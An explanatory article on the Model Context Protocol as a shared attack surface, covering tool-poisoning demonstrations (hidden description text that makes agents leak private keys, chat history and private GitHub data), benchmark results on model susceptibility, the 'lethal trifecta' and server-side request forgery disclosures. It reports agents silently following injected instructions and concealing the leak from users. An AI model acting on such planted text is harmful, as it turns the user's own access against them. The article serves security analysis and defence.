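# Shared tool protocols for AI agents as a common target for attack

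## How AI agents reach tools through a shared protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call outside tools, such as calendars, databases and file systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024, and within about a year ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and many other products supported it. Shared software has grown up around the standard, including kits for building connections, catalogues of ready-made ones, and services that run them. Two otherwise unrelated organizations can easily depend on the same piece of this software, so a flaw or malicious add-on in it can affect both.

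### Why a model needs tools

A large language model by itself can only take in and produce text. If someone asks whether they are free on Thursday afternoon, it can at best explain how to open their calendar. As Granados (2026) describes on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, the model lists steps for the user to carry out ("you become its hands") and guesses at whatever it cannot access.

An agent is a model with a set of tools. As IBM's *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?* defines it, the model chooses which tool to use, adapts as its environment changes and draws conclusions from what the tools return. In ordinary software, a developer who uses a code library writes the line that calls it and knows when that line will run. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that the developer of an MCP application has no such control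 by default, because the model decides which tools to call and when.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant, "Am I free on Thursday afternoon?" The AI application they are typing into, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, is the host. The program that offers the calendar tools is the server. The host contains a separate client to connect to each server, so a user who has added a calendar server and a file server has two clients running. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* and its specification page *Tools* (2026) describe the exchange as follows.

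1. The client asks the calendar server for its tools. The server returns a list in which each entry has a name, a tool description (text telling the model what the tool does and how to call it) and a schema that fixes which inputs the tool accepts. One tool might find events between two times, another might create an event.
2. The host collects the lists from all the user's servers and merges them into one catalogue. It puts these definitions in front of the model together with the user's question, which yields what *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) terms a composite prompt. All of it now sits in the model's context, the stretch of text from which the model works.
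3. The model writes out a call: the name of the event-finding tool, with noon and six o'clock on Thursday as the inputs.
4. The host intercepts the call, works out which client it belongs to and sends it on. The server looks in the calendar and returns a line of text, say a dentist's appointment from two to three.
5. The host adds that line to the conversation. The model reads it as further text and answers that the user is free from three.

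Everything between the model and the calendar passes through the host, which makes the host the obvious place for a check. Under the specification, there "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, and many developers have not followed it. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 open-source MCP applications and found that 90.8% log at least part of their activity and 77.2% have switches for turning servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% wait for approval before running a tool. The sample consists of public projects with at least ten stars (a user's mark of interest) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it counts a hobby project the same as a product with millions of users, so the share of users who get an approval prompt could be quite different.

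The list from step 1 can also change, because a server may add or alter tools at any time and notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. The host then typically refreshes the list given to the model. As a result, the description the model later receives may differ from the one the user looked at during installation.

### Why developers wanted a standard

Anthropic said at the launch that it created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) because every new data source needed its own custom implementation. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) divides the history of connecting AI to tools into three periods. Developers first wrote glue code by hand, then used proprietary add-ons such as ChatGPT plugins, which tied them to one vendor, and then adopted MCP.

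A shared protocol reduces the number of integrations developers have to write. If 20 AI applications each need to reach 500 services, private connectors require one for every pair, or 20 × 500 = 10,000. With a standard, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, for a total of 20 + 500 = 520. In general, for M applications and N services, the work shrinks from M × N connectors to M + N implementations, and a twenty-first application requires one more implementation instead of 500 more connectors. The 10,000 is an upper limit, since nobody would build a connector for every pair, but even a tenth of it is nearly twice 520.

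### Local and remote servers

With the STDIO transport, the host starts the server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output streams. A local server like this usually serves a single client. Unless someone restricts its access, it runs with the user's permissions and can open any file the user can.

A remote server runs on its provider's machines and typically serves many clients, which connect over HTTP, the standard web protocol. It therefore needs a way to determine whose calendar it may open, and for this MCP recommends OAuth, a widely used system for delegating access. An OAuth token is a credential that lets a program act on a user's account without the password, within stated permissions. For example, a token might let the program read events but not delete them.

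Where a server runs greatly affects its blast radius, meaning everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component. A malicious local server gives an attacker access to one person's computer and files. A compromised remote server may expose the accounts of everyone who uses it, but only as far as their tokens allow. A token limited to reading a calendar exposes only appointments, while one that covers the whole account, which is often easier to set up, also exposes mail and documents.

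### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Step 5 of the calendar request assumes that calendar entries come from the user. The user did enter the dentist's appointment, but in many calendars a stranger can add an entry by sending an invitation. The server returns the invitation's notes the same way it returned the appointment, as text in the model's context. If the notes contain an instruction and the model follows it, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection. The term covers any text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions.

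Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection is named after, because a database can keep commands and data apart. Language models have no such separation, so developers try to detect injected text, mark which passages are data, or train the model to give real instructions priority. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes all of these as attempts to separate instructions from data in a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that the problem may never be fully mitigated.

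The NCSC would rather have engineers think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The phrase comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the file that held the company's billing records, which the compiler had permission to write to but the user did not, and the compiler wrote its output over the records. In the calendar case, the agent is in the compiler's position. It can read the user's mail and files, and the sender of the invitation cannot. To use that access, the sender only needs to put a sentence where the model will read it.

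The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks on MCP proxy servers, which sit between a client and another service. Stricter authorization checks can fix the flaw in a proxy, but they do much less when malicious text misleads a model, because the model's calls come from the user's own agent with a valid token.

### What separate deployments have in common

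An attack surface is all the places where an attacker can try to get in. It is concentrated when many deployments share these places, so that work spent attacking one deployment helps in attacking all the others. MCP deployments share the specification, the SDKs and connecting programs, the registries and hosting services that supply servers, and the practice of letting the model read text from every server in one context.

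A weak rule in the specification reappears in every implementation that follows it. Gaire and colleagues argue that because MCP standardizes how models and tools interact, an attacker can repeat one successful attack pattern against many implementations.

SDKs (software development kits) provide ready-made code for building clients and servers, so the 520 separate implementations are less varied than their number might suggest. Of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, 81.1% use an official SDK. Servers rely on SDKs so commonly that *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) excluded any package that did not use a known one. (This filter is a little too strict, because the protocol lets developers write everything themselves, as the other 18.9% of applications in Majeed's study did on the client side.) Many implementations also share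 the software beneath the SDKs. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covered 8,060 servers, found that those written in Java overwhelmingly use the Spring framework, so a serious vulnerability in Spring could affect most of them. Other common parts include connecting programs, such as the small bridges that let a host made for local servers communicate with remote ones.

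Users find servers in registries, which are public catalogues that often let them install servers directly. Some companies also run servers for their customers. The largest registry in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* listed more than 20,000 servers. Developers get ordinary software packages through package managers, which set how a project declares its dependencies and where they come from. Majeed and colleagues found no equivalent in MCP, so each application handles dependencies in its own way.

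The common context is the least visible of these, and it fits poorly with the protocol's stated design. Under a principle on the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This can hold between the servers themselves, since the calendar server receives none of the file server's messages. But the host gives the model text from both, and the model can include something from one server's result in its next call to the other. It is hard to say how many people this affects. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that 80.9% of 341 clients supported only one server connection. This doesn't show that using several servers is rare, because the figure counts clients rather than users, and Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code both connect to several servers at once.

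An attacker who finds a flaw in one of 10,000 private connectors can exploit only the application and service it links, and has to start again for the next pair. A flaw in a popular SDK can expose many projects at once. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a precedent in npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, where earlier researchers showed that one vulnerable package can expose hundreds of thousands of projects that depend on it. Sharing an SDK also helps defenders, because one corrected release repairs every project that installs it, though much depends on how quickly people update. The 10,000 private connectors would also have contained plenty of bugs that nobody was looking for.

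### How widely people use MCP, and who runs it

The maintainers released a major revision of the specification on 28 July 2026. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported that day that its four main SDKs were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed one billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported over 400 million downloads a month, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

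These download figures don't measure deployments. npm's 2014 post *numeric precision matters* explains that a download is one successful delivery of a package file, whether to a person, an automated build server, a mirror or a robot that fetches everything for analysis. A company that tests its software on a fresh machine fifty times a day can add fifty downloads a day, while a remote server with a million users may have needed only one. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls Python's download counts "highly inaccurate" because caches lower them, scripts raise them and mirrors can do either. A fourfold rise within a year probably reflects real growth, but the figures are a poor guide to how many deployments exist.

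Nobody seems to have a good count of MCP deployments, so estimates of how many users a given flaw affected deserve some suspicion. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) searched GitHub in June 2026 and kept 33,319 MCP-related projects after filtering out empty, inactive and toy ones. Of these, 93.7% use MCP for some other purpose and do not study, extend or secure it. But a project on GitHub may not be running anywhere. Registry listings are no better a guide, which is why *Exposed by Design* probed live servers.

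In December 2025, Anthropic gave the MCP standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund together, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Its governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the existing maintainers still make technical decisions (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers can change the specification and the official SDKs, but they do not have the same control over the thousands of servers that other people write, or over whether a host asks its user before a tool runs.

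## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions: the Invariant Labs demonstrations

Hosts that ask for approval before running a tool usually show the user only the tool's name or a short label, while the model receives the whole description, which can be any length. The operator of a malicious server can therefore put instructions in the description that the model will read and the user won't. On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs named this kind of prompt injection "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company advertised its own security software for AI agents in the same post, but other researchers have since reproduced the basic attack many times.

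### What the model reads and what the user sees

Invariant's researchers wrote a working tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular AI code editor. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to read two files on the user's machine and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. One file typically holds credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. They also instructed the model not to mention the files and to fill its reply with an explanation of arithmetic. The model complied, and the malicious server received both files.

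Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box showed only a summary. Even the expanded view left out the stolen key, so the user saw what looked like a request to add numbers.

Three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described a variant that steals the conversation itself. The poisoned description tells the model to forward everything said so far when the user types a common phrase chosen by the attacker. The attack doesn't require access to files, so a host that blocks its agent from the file system is still exposed.

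### The WhatsApp demonstration

Both of these attacks require the model to call a tool on the malicious server, which leaves a trace that a careful user might notice. Invariant's first post also described an experiment that didn't need this call. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and to a malicious server with another addition tool. The addition tool's description gave a false technical reason why the email tool had to send all mail to the attacker's address. When the user asked to email somebody else, the agent used the attacker's address and didn't mention it.

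Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) applied the idea to private messages. The trusted server was whatsapp-mcp, which connects a personal WhatsApp account to an AI application so that the agent can read chats and send messages. The malicious server offered a tool that returns a fact of the day. The user approved the tool at installation, when its description covered only that function. From the second launch onward, the server kept the tool's name but replaced its description with instructions for the model to send outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history in them.

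The user then asked the agent to send an ordinary message. The model had both servers' descriptions in its context and treated the malicious one as a rule about how WhatsApp worked. It called the trusted server's sending tool with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the body, and the tool sent the message.

The attack required no flaw in the trusted server, because the agent was the confused deputy. The server received a correctly formed request from a legitimate client to perform one of its intended functions. It could not check the recipient against what the user had asked for, because MCP's design principles say that servers should not have access to the whole conversation. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the message was sent from the user's own account to the attacker as its recipient.

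The attack worked without anyone calling the malicious tool and without the two servers communicating. Invariant pointed out that isolating the malicious server from the rest of the machine would therefore have been useless. The server did all its damage by supplying a paragraph of text, which every server has to be able to do.

Approval at installation failed because the server later replaced the description the user had approved, and clients did not notify users of the change. But the replacement mainly made the attack harder to spot. Many clients did not show full descriptions anyway, and a user approving a fact-of-the-day tool has no reason to think the decision affects WhatsApp. Servers that turn malicious after approval have since appeared outside the laboratory, and a later section covers one.

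Cursor asked the user for a second approval when the agent was about to send the message. The dialog showed a bare phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history came after a long run of blank space, which pushed it past the right edge of a box whose scrollbar Cursor hid by default. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven hosts in November 2025 and found that users still had to scroll sideways to see complete values in the dialogs of Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline.

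### MCPTox and the models of 2025

Invariant showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed or with which models. Wang, Gao and colleagues published the first large measurement, *MCPTox*, in August 2025. They wrote 1,348 test cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. Each case paired an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. They gave a model the request and the server's real tool list with the poisoned tool added, then recorded which call the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harmful thing, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

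Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. The most successful attacks, at 46.7%, altered the inputs of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. Wang and colleagues suggest that these are harder for a model to notice because the call matches the request and only one detail is wrong.

Attacks rarely failed because a model detected them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Mostly the models ignored the planted text, and weaker models did so more often. Attacks on Alibaba's small Qwen3-8b, for example, succeeded 14.0% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 41.8% with it on. Based on this pattern, Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack relies on a model's skill at following instructions.

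MCPTox recorded tool calls without checking what they would have done. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 poisoned tools in an isolated environment and inspected the files and logs for actual damage. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the eight models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. Attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model still completed more than 90% of the users' own requests on average, so a victim would usually have seen nothing wrong. Poisoning a familiar tool, such as a file reader, worked more often than introducing a new one (95.2% against 82.8%).

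### Whether newer models resist better

Some do, by a wide margin, but it depends on the developer. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 18 models through 45 attack scenarios in each of 12 configurations on 22–24 July 2026, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven configurations were agent frameworks (libraries for building agents, such as LangChain), and one was a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface. In each combination, the agent had a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers' web server logged anything that reached it.

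After the removal of errors and combinations that could not run, the attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 cases, or 22.9%. The differences between models are much more informative than this average:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
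| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

An attack counted as successful whenever the agent made the harmful call. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached their web server in only 255 runs, 2.8% of the total. That figure underestimates the danger because in about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself, which in this experiment recorded the call and sent nothing on. A real attacker running that server would already have had whatever the call contained.

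These numbers are much lower than those from MCPTox, but the difference doesn't show that models have become several times safer. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox, 90.0% in the tests of Liu and colleagues, and 3.6% here. The same model would not have improved that much. More likely, it seldom got as far as using tools properly in this setup. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model finishes the task when nobody is attacking it, so a model that is bad at using tools would look resistant.

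Comparisons within the one experiment are safer. The rate fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Sonnet 5, but it doubled between Mistral Large 2 and Large 3. Newer models are not automatically better, and the improvement at Anthropic probably comes from deliberate training. The way Anthropic's models resist has also changed. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 runs (about 42%), whereas no model in MCPTox had a refusal rate as high as 3%. However, in four of the ten runs where Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

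Shaikh and Montaruli caution that these low rates come from scenarios based on published techniques, so some models may have seen very similar text in training. Invariant's examples have been on the web since April 2025, and many later papers reprint them. A rate of 0.4% against known attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would handle a new one. The figure for Fable 5 also excludes runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output.

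Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (October 2026), in *COPEX*, reported less reassuring results. They tested different models with the same surrounding software. In the test closest to the WhatsApp demonstration, where a description alters the inputs of the user's call, the attack succeeded in none of 15 attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, 10 against GPT-5.5, 14 against Grok 4.3 and all 15 against Gemini 3.1. Fifteen attempts per model is a very small sample. In a smaller run, the same attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in only one of five attempts, so its true success rate against that model could lie almost anywhere between the two results. The large gap between Opus and Gemini is harder to attribute to chance.

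When a poisoned description claimed that another tool had to run first, even Opus 4.7 made the unnecessary call in 40% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 80%. An unnecessary call looks much less alarming than a request to read a private key, which may be why models that refuse to read the key still make the call.

Milder wording seems to get past newer models in other tests too. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) changed tool descriptions only slightly, for example to make a search tool favour personal information. This led to unsafe calls in up to 36% of trials across three models, including GPT-5.3. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers a related interface through which web pages offer tools to agents. In its five tests that used misleading descriptions, the average attack success rate fell only from about 39% for GPT-4o and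 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 30% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate did not fall in two of the five tests, although one of those attacks had not worked on the older models either.

The best current models reliably refuse the crude form of the attack that Invariant demonstrated. Models have improved much less at resisting subtler text, and many people use agents built on models that have not improved at all.

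### What the surrounding software adds

A host could protect its users even if the model followed hidden instructions. Huang and colleagues tested seven hosts with four poisoned tools, and Cursor failed all four tests. The other six hosts blocked the attack completely in 16 of 24 tests, partly in seven, and failed outright in one. These results don't really support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because Cursor ran with its default selection of models while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Desktop, Cline and the coding assistant Continue all blocked the file-reading attack, which closely resembled Invariant's first example, but in each case it was blocked because the model itself refused.

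Agent frameworks provide even less protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the 11 in their study and found none that checks a tool description before passing it to the model. For nine of the 12 configurations, the overall attack success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, but by accident. It rejects two tools with the same name, and in 14 of the scenarios the malicious server had reused a legitimate tool's name.

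The two researchers sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all of them. The response for the MCP SDK was that the host is responsible for protecting against altered descriptions and should review tool calls. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that an attacker would already need to control a server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers as they would any other outside service, but it promised to clarify its documentation.

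Each answer is reasonable for its own component. A library that silently rewrote descriptions, for example, would cause other problems. But together the answers leave the decision to the model and the user. The user often cannot see the description, and most of the applications Majeed and colleagues studied run tools without waiting for approval.

### A weakness of models or of the protocol?

Two days after the WhatsApp post, Willison (2025) objected in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that these vulnerabilities are "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself". Willison, a programmer who had been writing about prompt injection for years, argued that they arise whenever a model has tools and reads text from an untrusted source. The WhatsApp server could be vulnerable even with no malicious server installed, because a stranger could send the user a message containing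 instructions.

Invariant added an experiment of this kind to its post on the same day. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the attacker's message, followed it, and leaked the victim's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder than the first, and the researchers had to adapt their text to where it would appear. They suspected that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, possibly because developers train models to rank instructions by source.

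Willison is right about the cause. Rewriting the MCP specification would not teach a model to tell instructions from data, and an application with hand-written connectors to WhatsApp would be vulnerable to the same message. But the protocol affects who writes the text that the model trusts. An application's developers normally write the tool descriptions for hand-written connectors, whereas with MCP the server's publisher writes them and the host loads them at run time. *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, identifies this run-time discovery of tools as the main difference from earlier arrangements and concludes that servers in effect control the client.

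A poisoned description also reaches further than a poisoned message. A message can do harm only after the agent fetches it, whereas the description is typically in the context from the start, whatever the user asks for. It can also affect how the agent uses tools from every other connected server. Thousands of people may install the same trusted server, with the same tool names, so an attacker can write one description that works against all of them.

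In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure how much MCP itself adds to the success of attacks. They delivered the same malicious text to three models from 2024, through MCP and through direct function calls. Attacks that spread from one server's tools to another's succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. The overall success rate with one compromised server rose from 47.8% when it was the only server to 78.3% when it was one of five.

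The first comparison is hard to interpret. The same words should affect a model in much the same way however they arrive, and an application that calls all its tools directly also tends to put their results into one context. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the gap to the lack of boundaries between servers but don't show which part of their setup caused it. They also placed the malicious text in tool results and other server content rather than in tool descriptions. The rise with the number of servers is easier to believe, since each additional server gives a misled model more to read and more ways to act.

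Maloyan and Namiot also tried blocking all data flow between servers. The attack success rate fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, but the agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, down from 94.2%. Much of the point of connecting several servers is to let the agent use data from one in another, and the attacks depend on the same ability.

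## Agents tricked into misusing their own access: the GitHub server and the 2026 agent disclosures

A poisoned tool description only affects people who have connected the attacker's server, but connecting only to servers from trusted companies doesn't prevent every attack. In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs got an AI assistant to publish a user's private data through GitHub's own server, with no malicious server involved.

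### The GitHub demonstration

Developers store their code on GitHub in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository and post issues in it, which are usually bug reports or suggestions. Only the owner and the people they invite can see a private repository. Many developers have both kinds under one account, and GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with both.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones containing personal projects and information about the user. The researchers posted an issue in the public repository. It looked like a suggestion about crediting the project's author but contained instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Opus 4 in Claude Desktop to look at the open issues.

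1. The agent fetched the issues from the public repository, which brought the attacker's text into the model's context.
2. The model followed that text and called the server's reading tools on the private repositories. The server was working on the user's account, so it returned their contents.
3. The model put some of what it had read into a pull request (a proposed change to a repository's files), and the server opened the pull request in the public repository.

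Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, so an attacker could have collected the data by visiting the page. The data included the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default. Invariant's researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though they give no figures. A user who read the requests would have had a fair chance of stopping this attack, because someone who only wants to look at issues would not expect a pull request. The chance would be much smaller if the user had asked the agent to fix the issues, since developers normally submit fixes as pull requests.

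### A fault without a broken part

Apart from the model, everything in this chain worked as its developers intended. GitHub lets strangers post issues because open projects depend on bug reports from people they don't know. The server returned an issue and files the user was allowed to read, and opened a pull request the user was allowed to open. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the demonstration used no bug in the server, and that the agent could reach private data because the server works through the user's account.

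The fault was that one token gave access both to a repository where strangers can write and to repositories where the owner keeps private material. The token allowed the request for a private file, and GitHub could check that, but nothing in the request showed that a stranger's text had prompted it. If the token had covered only the Pac-Man repository, step 2 would have failed however thoroughly the attacker had misled the model.

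Invariant Labs opens its post by announcing a "critical vulnerability" in the GitHub server, but later says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem alone. The later description is more accurate. Invariant Labs also says that any agent using the server is affected, whatever its model. Every model does get the same broad access, but the researchers report a demonstration with only one model in one host and give no success rate. Shaikh and Montaruli found in their tool-poisoning tests that susceptibility varies greatly between models.

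### The lethal trifecta

On the day of the disclosure, Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, described the case as an example of the "lethal trifecta". He set out the idea fully three weeks later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker can get in front of the model
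- a way to send data out

The GitHub server by itself could read private repositories, return issues written by strangers, and open public pull requests. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the theft, but some would have been much harder for the user to do without than others.

Access to private data would have been the easiest to remove, because the user had asked only about the public repository. If the agent's token had covered only that repository, the planted issue could still have led the agent to open a pull request, but the attacker would have learned nothing new from it, and the owner would only have had to close it.

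The agent's task was to read strangers' issues, so removing the untrusted content would have defeated the purpose. A host could show the agent only issues posted by people with write access to the project, but the owner would then have to read everyone else's bug reports without help. Filtering issues would also leave other routes open, since an attacker can place text in a README (a project's introductory page) or in a comment on a pull request.

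A read-only server would have kept the agent from leaking data through GitHub. But Willison warns that almost any tool that makes a web request can leak data, even by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. A user who connects a read-only GitHub server and a web browsing tool to the same agent has all three elements again.

This last problem is why Willison thinks MCP worsens a weakness much older than the protocol. He lists 14 products in which researchers had found such data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the data's way out, which they could do because each controlled its whole product. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, so a user can assemble the trifecta from three servers that are each harmless alone, and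 no vendor can notice.

Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick any such agent has held up less well. The best models of 2026 nearly always resist the known forms of tool poisoning, and they would probably do better than Claude Opus 4 did against an issue like this one. The trifecta is more useful for identifying what an attacker cannot do, because if any of its three elements is missing, the theft fails even when the model is completely fooled. But it covers only theft, and an agent that holds no secrets can still do harm if it can change other people's code.

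Invariant Labs proposed separating the three elements by limiting an agent to one repository per session. After reading the Pac-Man issues, the agent could not open a private repository until the user started a new session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, and it says the agent keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries." That claim is optimistic, because developers often need to work on two related repositories at once. The published rule also covers only GitHub's tools, so an agent that read a malicious issue could still take data from the user's email through another server.

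The one-repository rule is still sounder than a filter that tries to recognize malicious text, because it doesn't depend on how an instruction is phrased. Invariant's researchers report that many off-the-shelf detectors missed their attack. Willison objects to detectors in general, because vendors typically advertise that they catch about 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". There are endless ways to phrase an instruction, so an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

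### What GitHub changed, and what vendors left unannounced

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a check to the remote version of its server. The check scans tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, and is meant to keep those secrets from leaving the user's control. The company presented it as protection against prompt injection and made it free on all plans.

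Secret scanning would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because it relies on the recognizable formats that credentials tend to have, and a salary or a plan to move abroad has no such format. It does guard against one of the worst outcomes, the theft of a credential that an attacker can use to get into other systems. But the agent still has access to both public and private repositories.

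Vendors do not always tell users about flaws of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes prompt injection flaws that researchers reported in the three companies' agents. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the finding about its Copilot agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid a $500 reward in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed sum for a flaw in a Gemini agent. Anthropic revised the security section of its documentation. None of the three companies published an advisory or a CVE.

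Companies' scanners check installed software against the CVE catalogue, so they miss flaws that aren't listed there. Customers who pin their software to an approved version are especially exposed, because they can remain on a vulnerable one indefinitely. Invariant's case was missing from the catalogue because the server had no faulty version to list, but the agents in The Next Web's article did have vulnerable versions.

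### The Mohiuddin disclosures

Google did publish a CVE in July 2026 for a more conventional flaw reported by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) names five organizations that fixed the same type of mistake in their MCP servers after Mohiuddin's reports: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia.

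The mistake is server-side request forgery (SSRF). Some MCP servers accept a web address from the agent and fetch whatever is there. These servers often run inside an organization's network, where they can reach internal systems that outsiders can't. If a server doesn't check where the address leads, anyone who can influence the agent can make the server send requests to those systems. On some cloud machines, one of the reachable services provides credentials. This is another confused deputy problem, but here the server is the deputy, and the attacker exploits its position in the network.

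Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned up the input it received but then followed redirects without checking them, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026). An attacker could give it a permitted address that redirected to a forbidden one. The entry lists a malicious prompt as one way to trigger this. The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rated its severity 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix checks the network addresses the toolbox connects to.

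At JPMorgan, the flaw was in a server for searching documentation. One of its tools fetched pages only from an approved list of sites, but another fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank's changes introduced the flaw.

The evidence for the five cases is uneven. Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin and describes the flaw in detail. For JPMorgan and Weaviate, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's own update. In it, Mohiuddin says that the bank's security team confirmed the finding, which he describes as medium severity, and deployed a fix. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers still have open findings, including one that handles Veterans Affairs claims. An open finding is a researcher's report that the operator has not resolved, and some turn out to be wrong or unimportant.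 The ten cases also don't show how common the flaw is, because that would require knowing how many servers Mohiuddin examined and found to be sound.

None of this shows that anyone has used the flaws to attack a real organization, and Google's entry lists exploitation as unreported. Mohiuddin also wrote a scanner that looks for SSRF and similar flaws in MCP servers. He describes it in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft, which names him as Syed, reports that the scanner found the flaw in purpose-built test servers and leaves trials on production systems for later. It cites MCPTox as evidence that these flaws are exploitable in practice, but MCPTox tested whether models obey poisoned descriptions,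 not whether servers check addresses.

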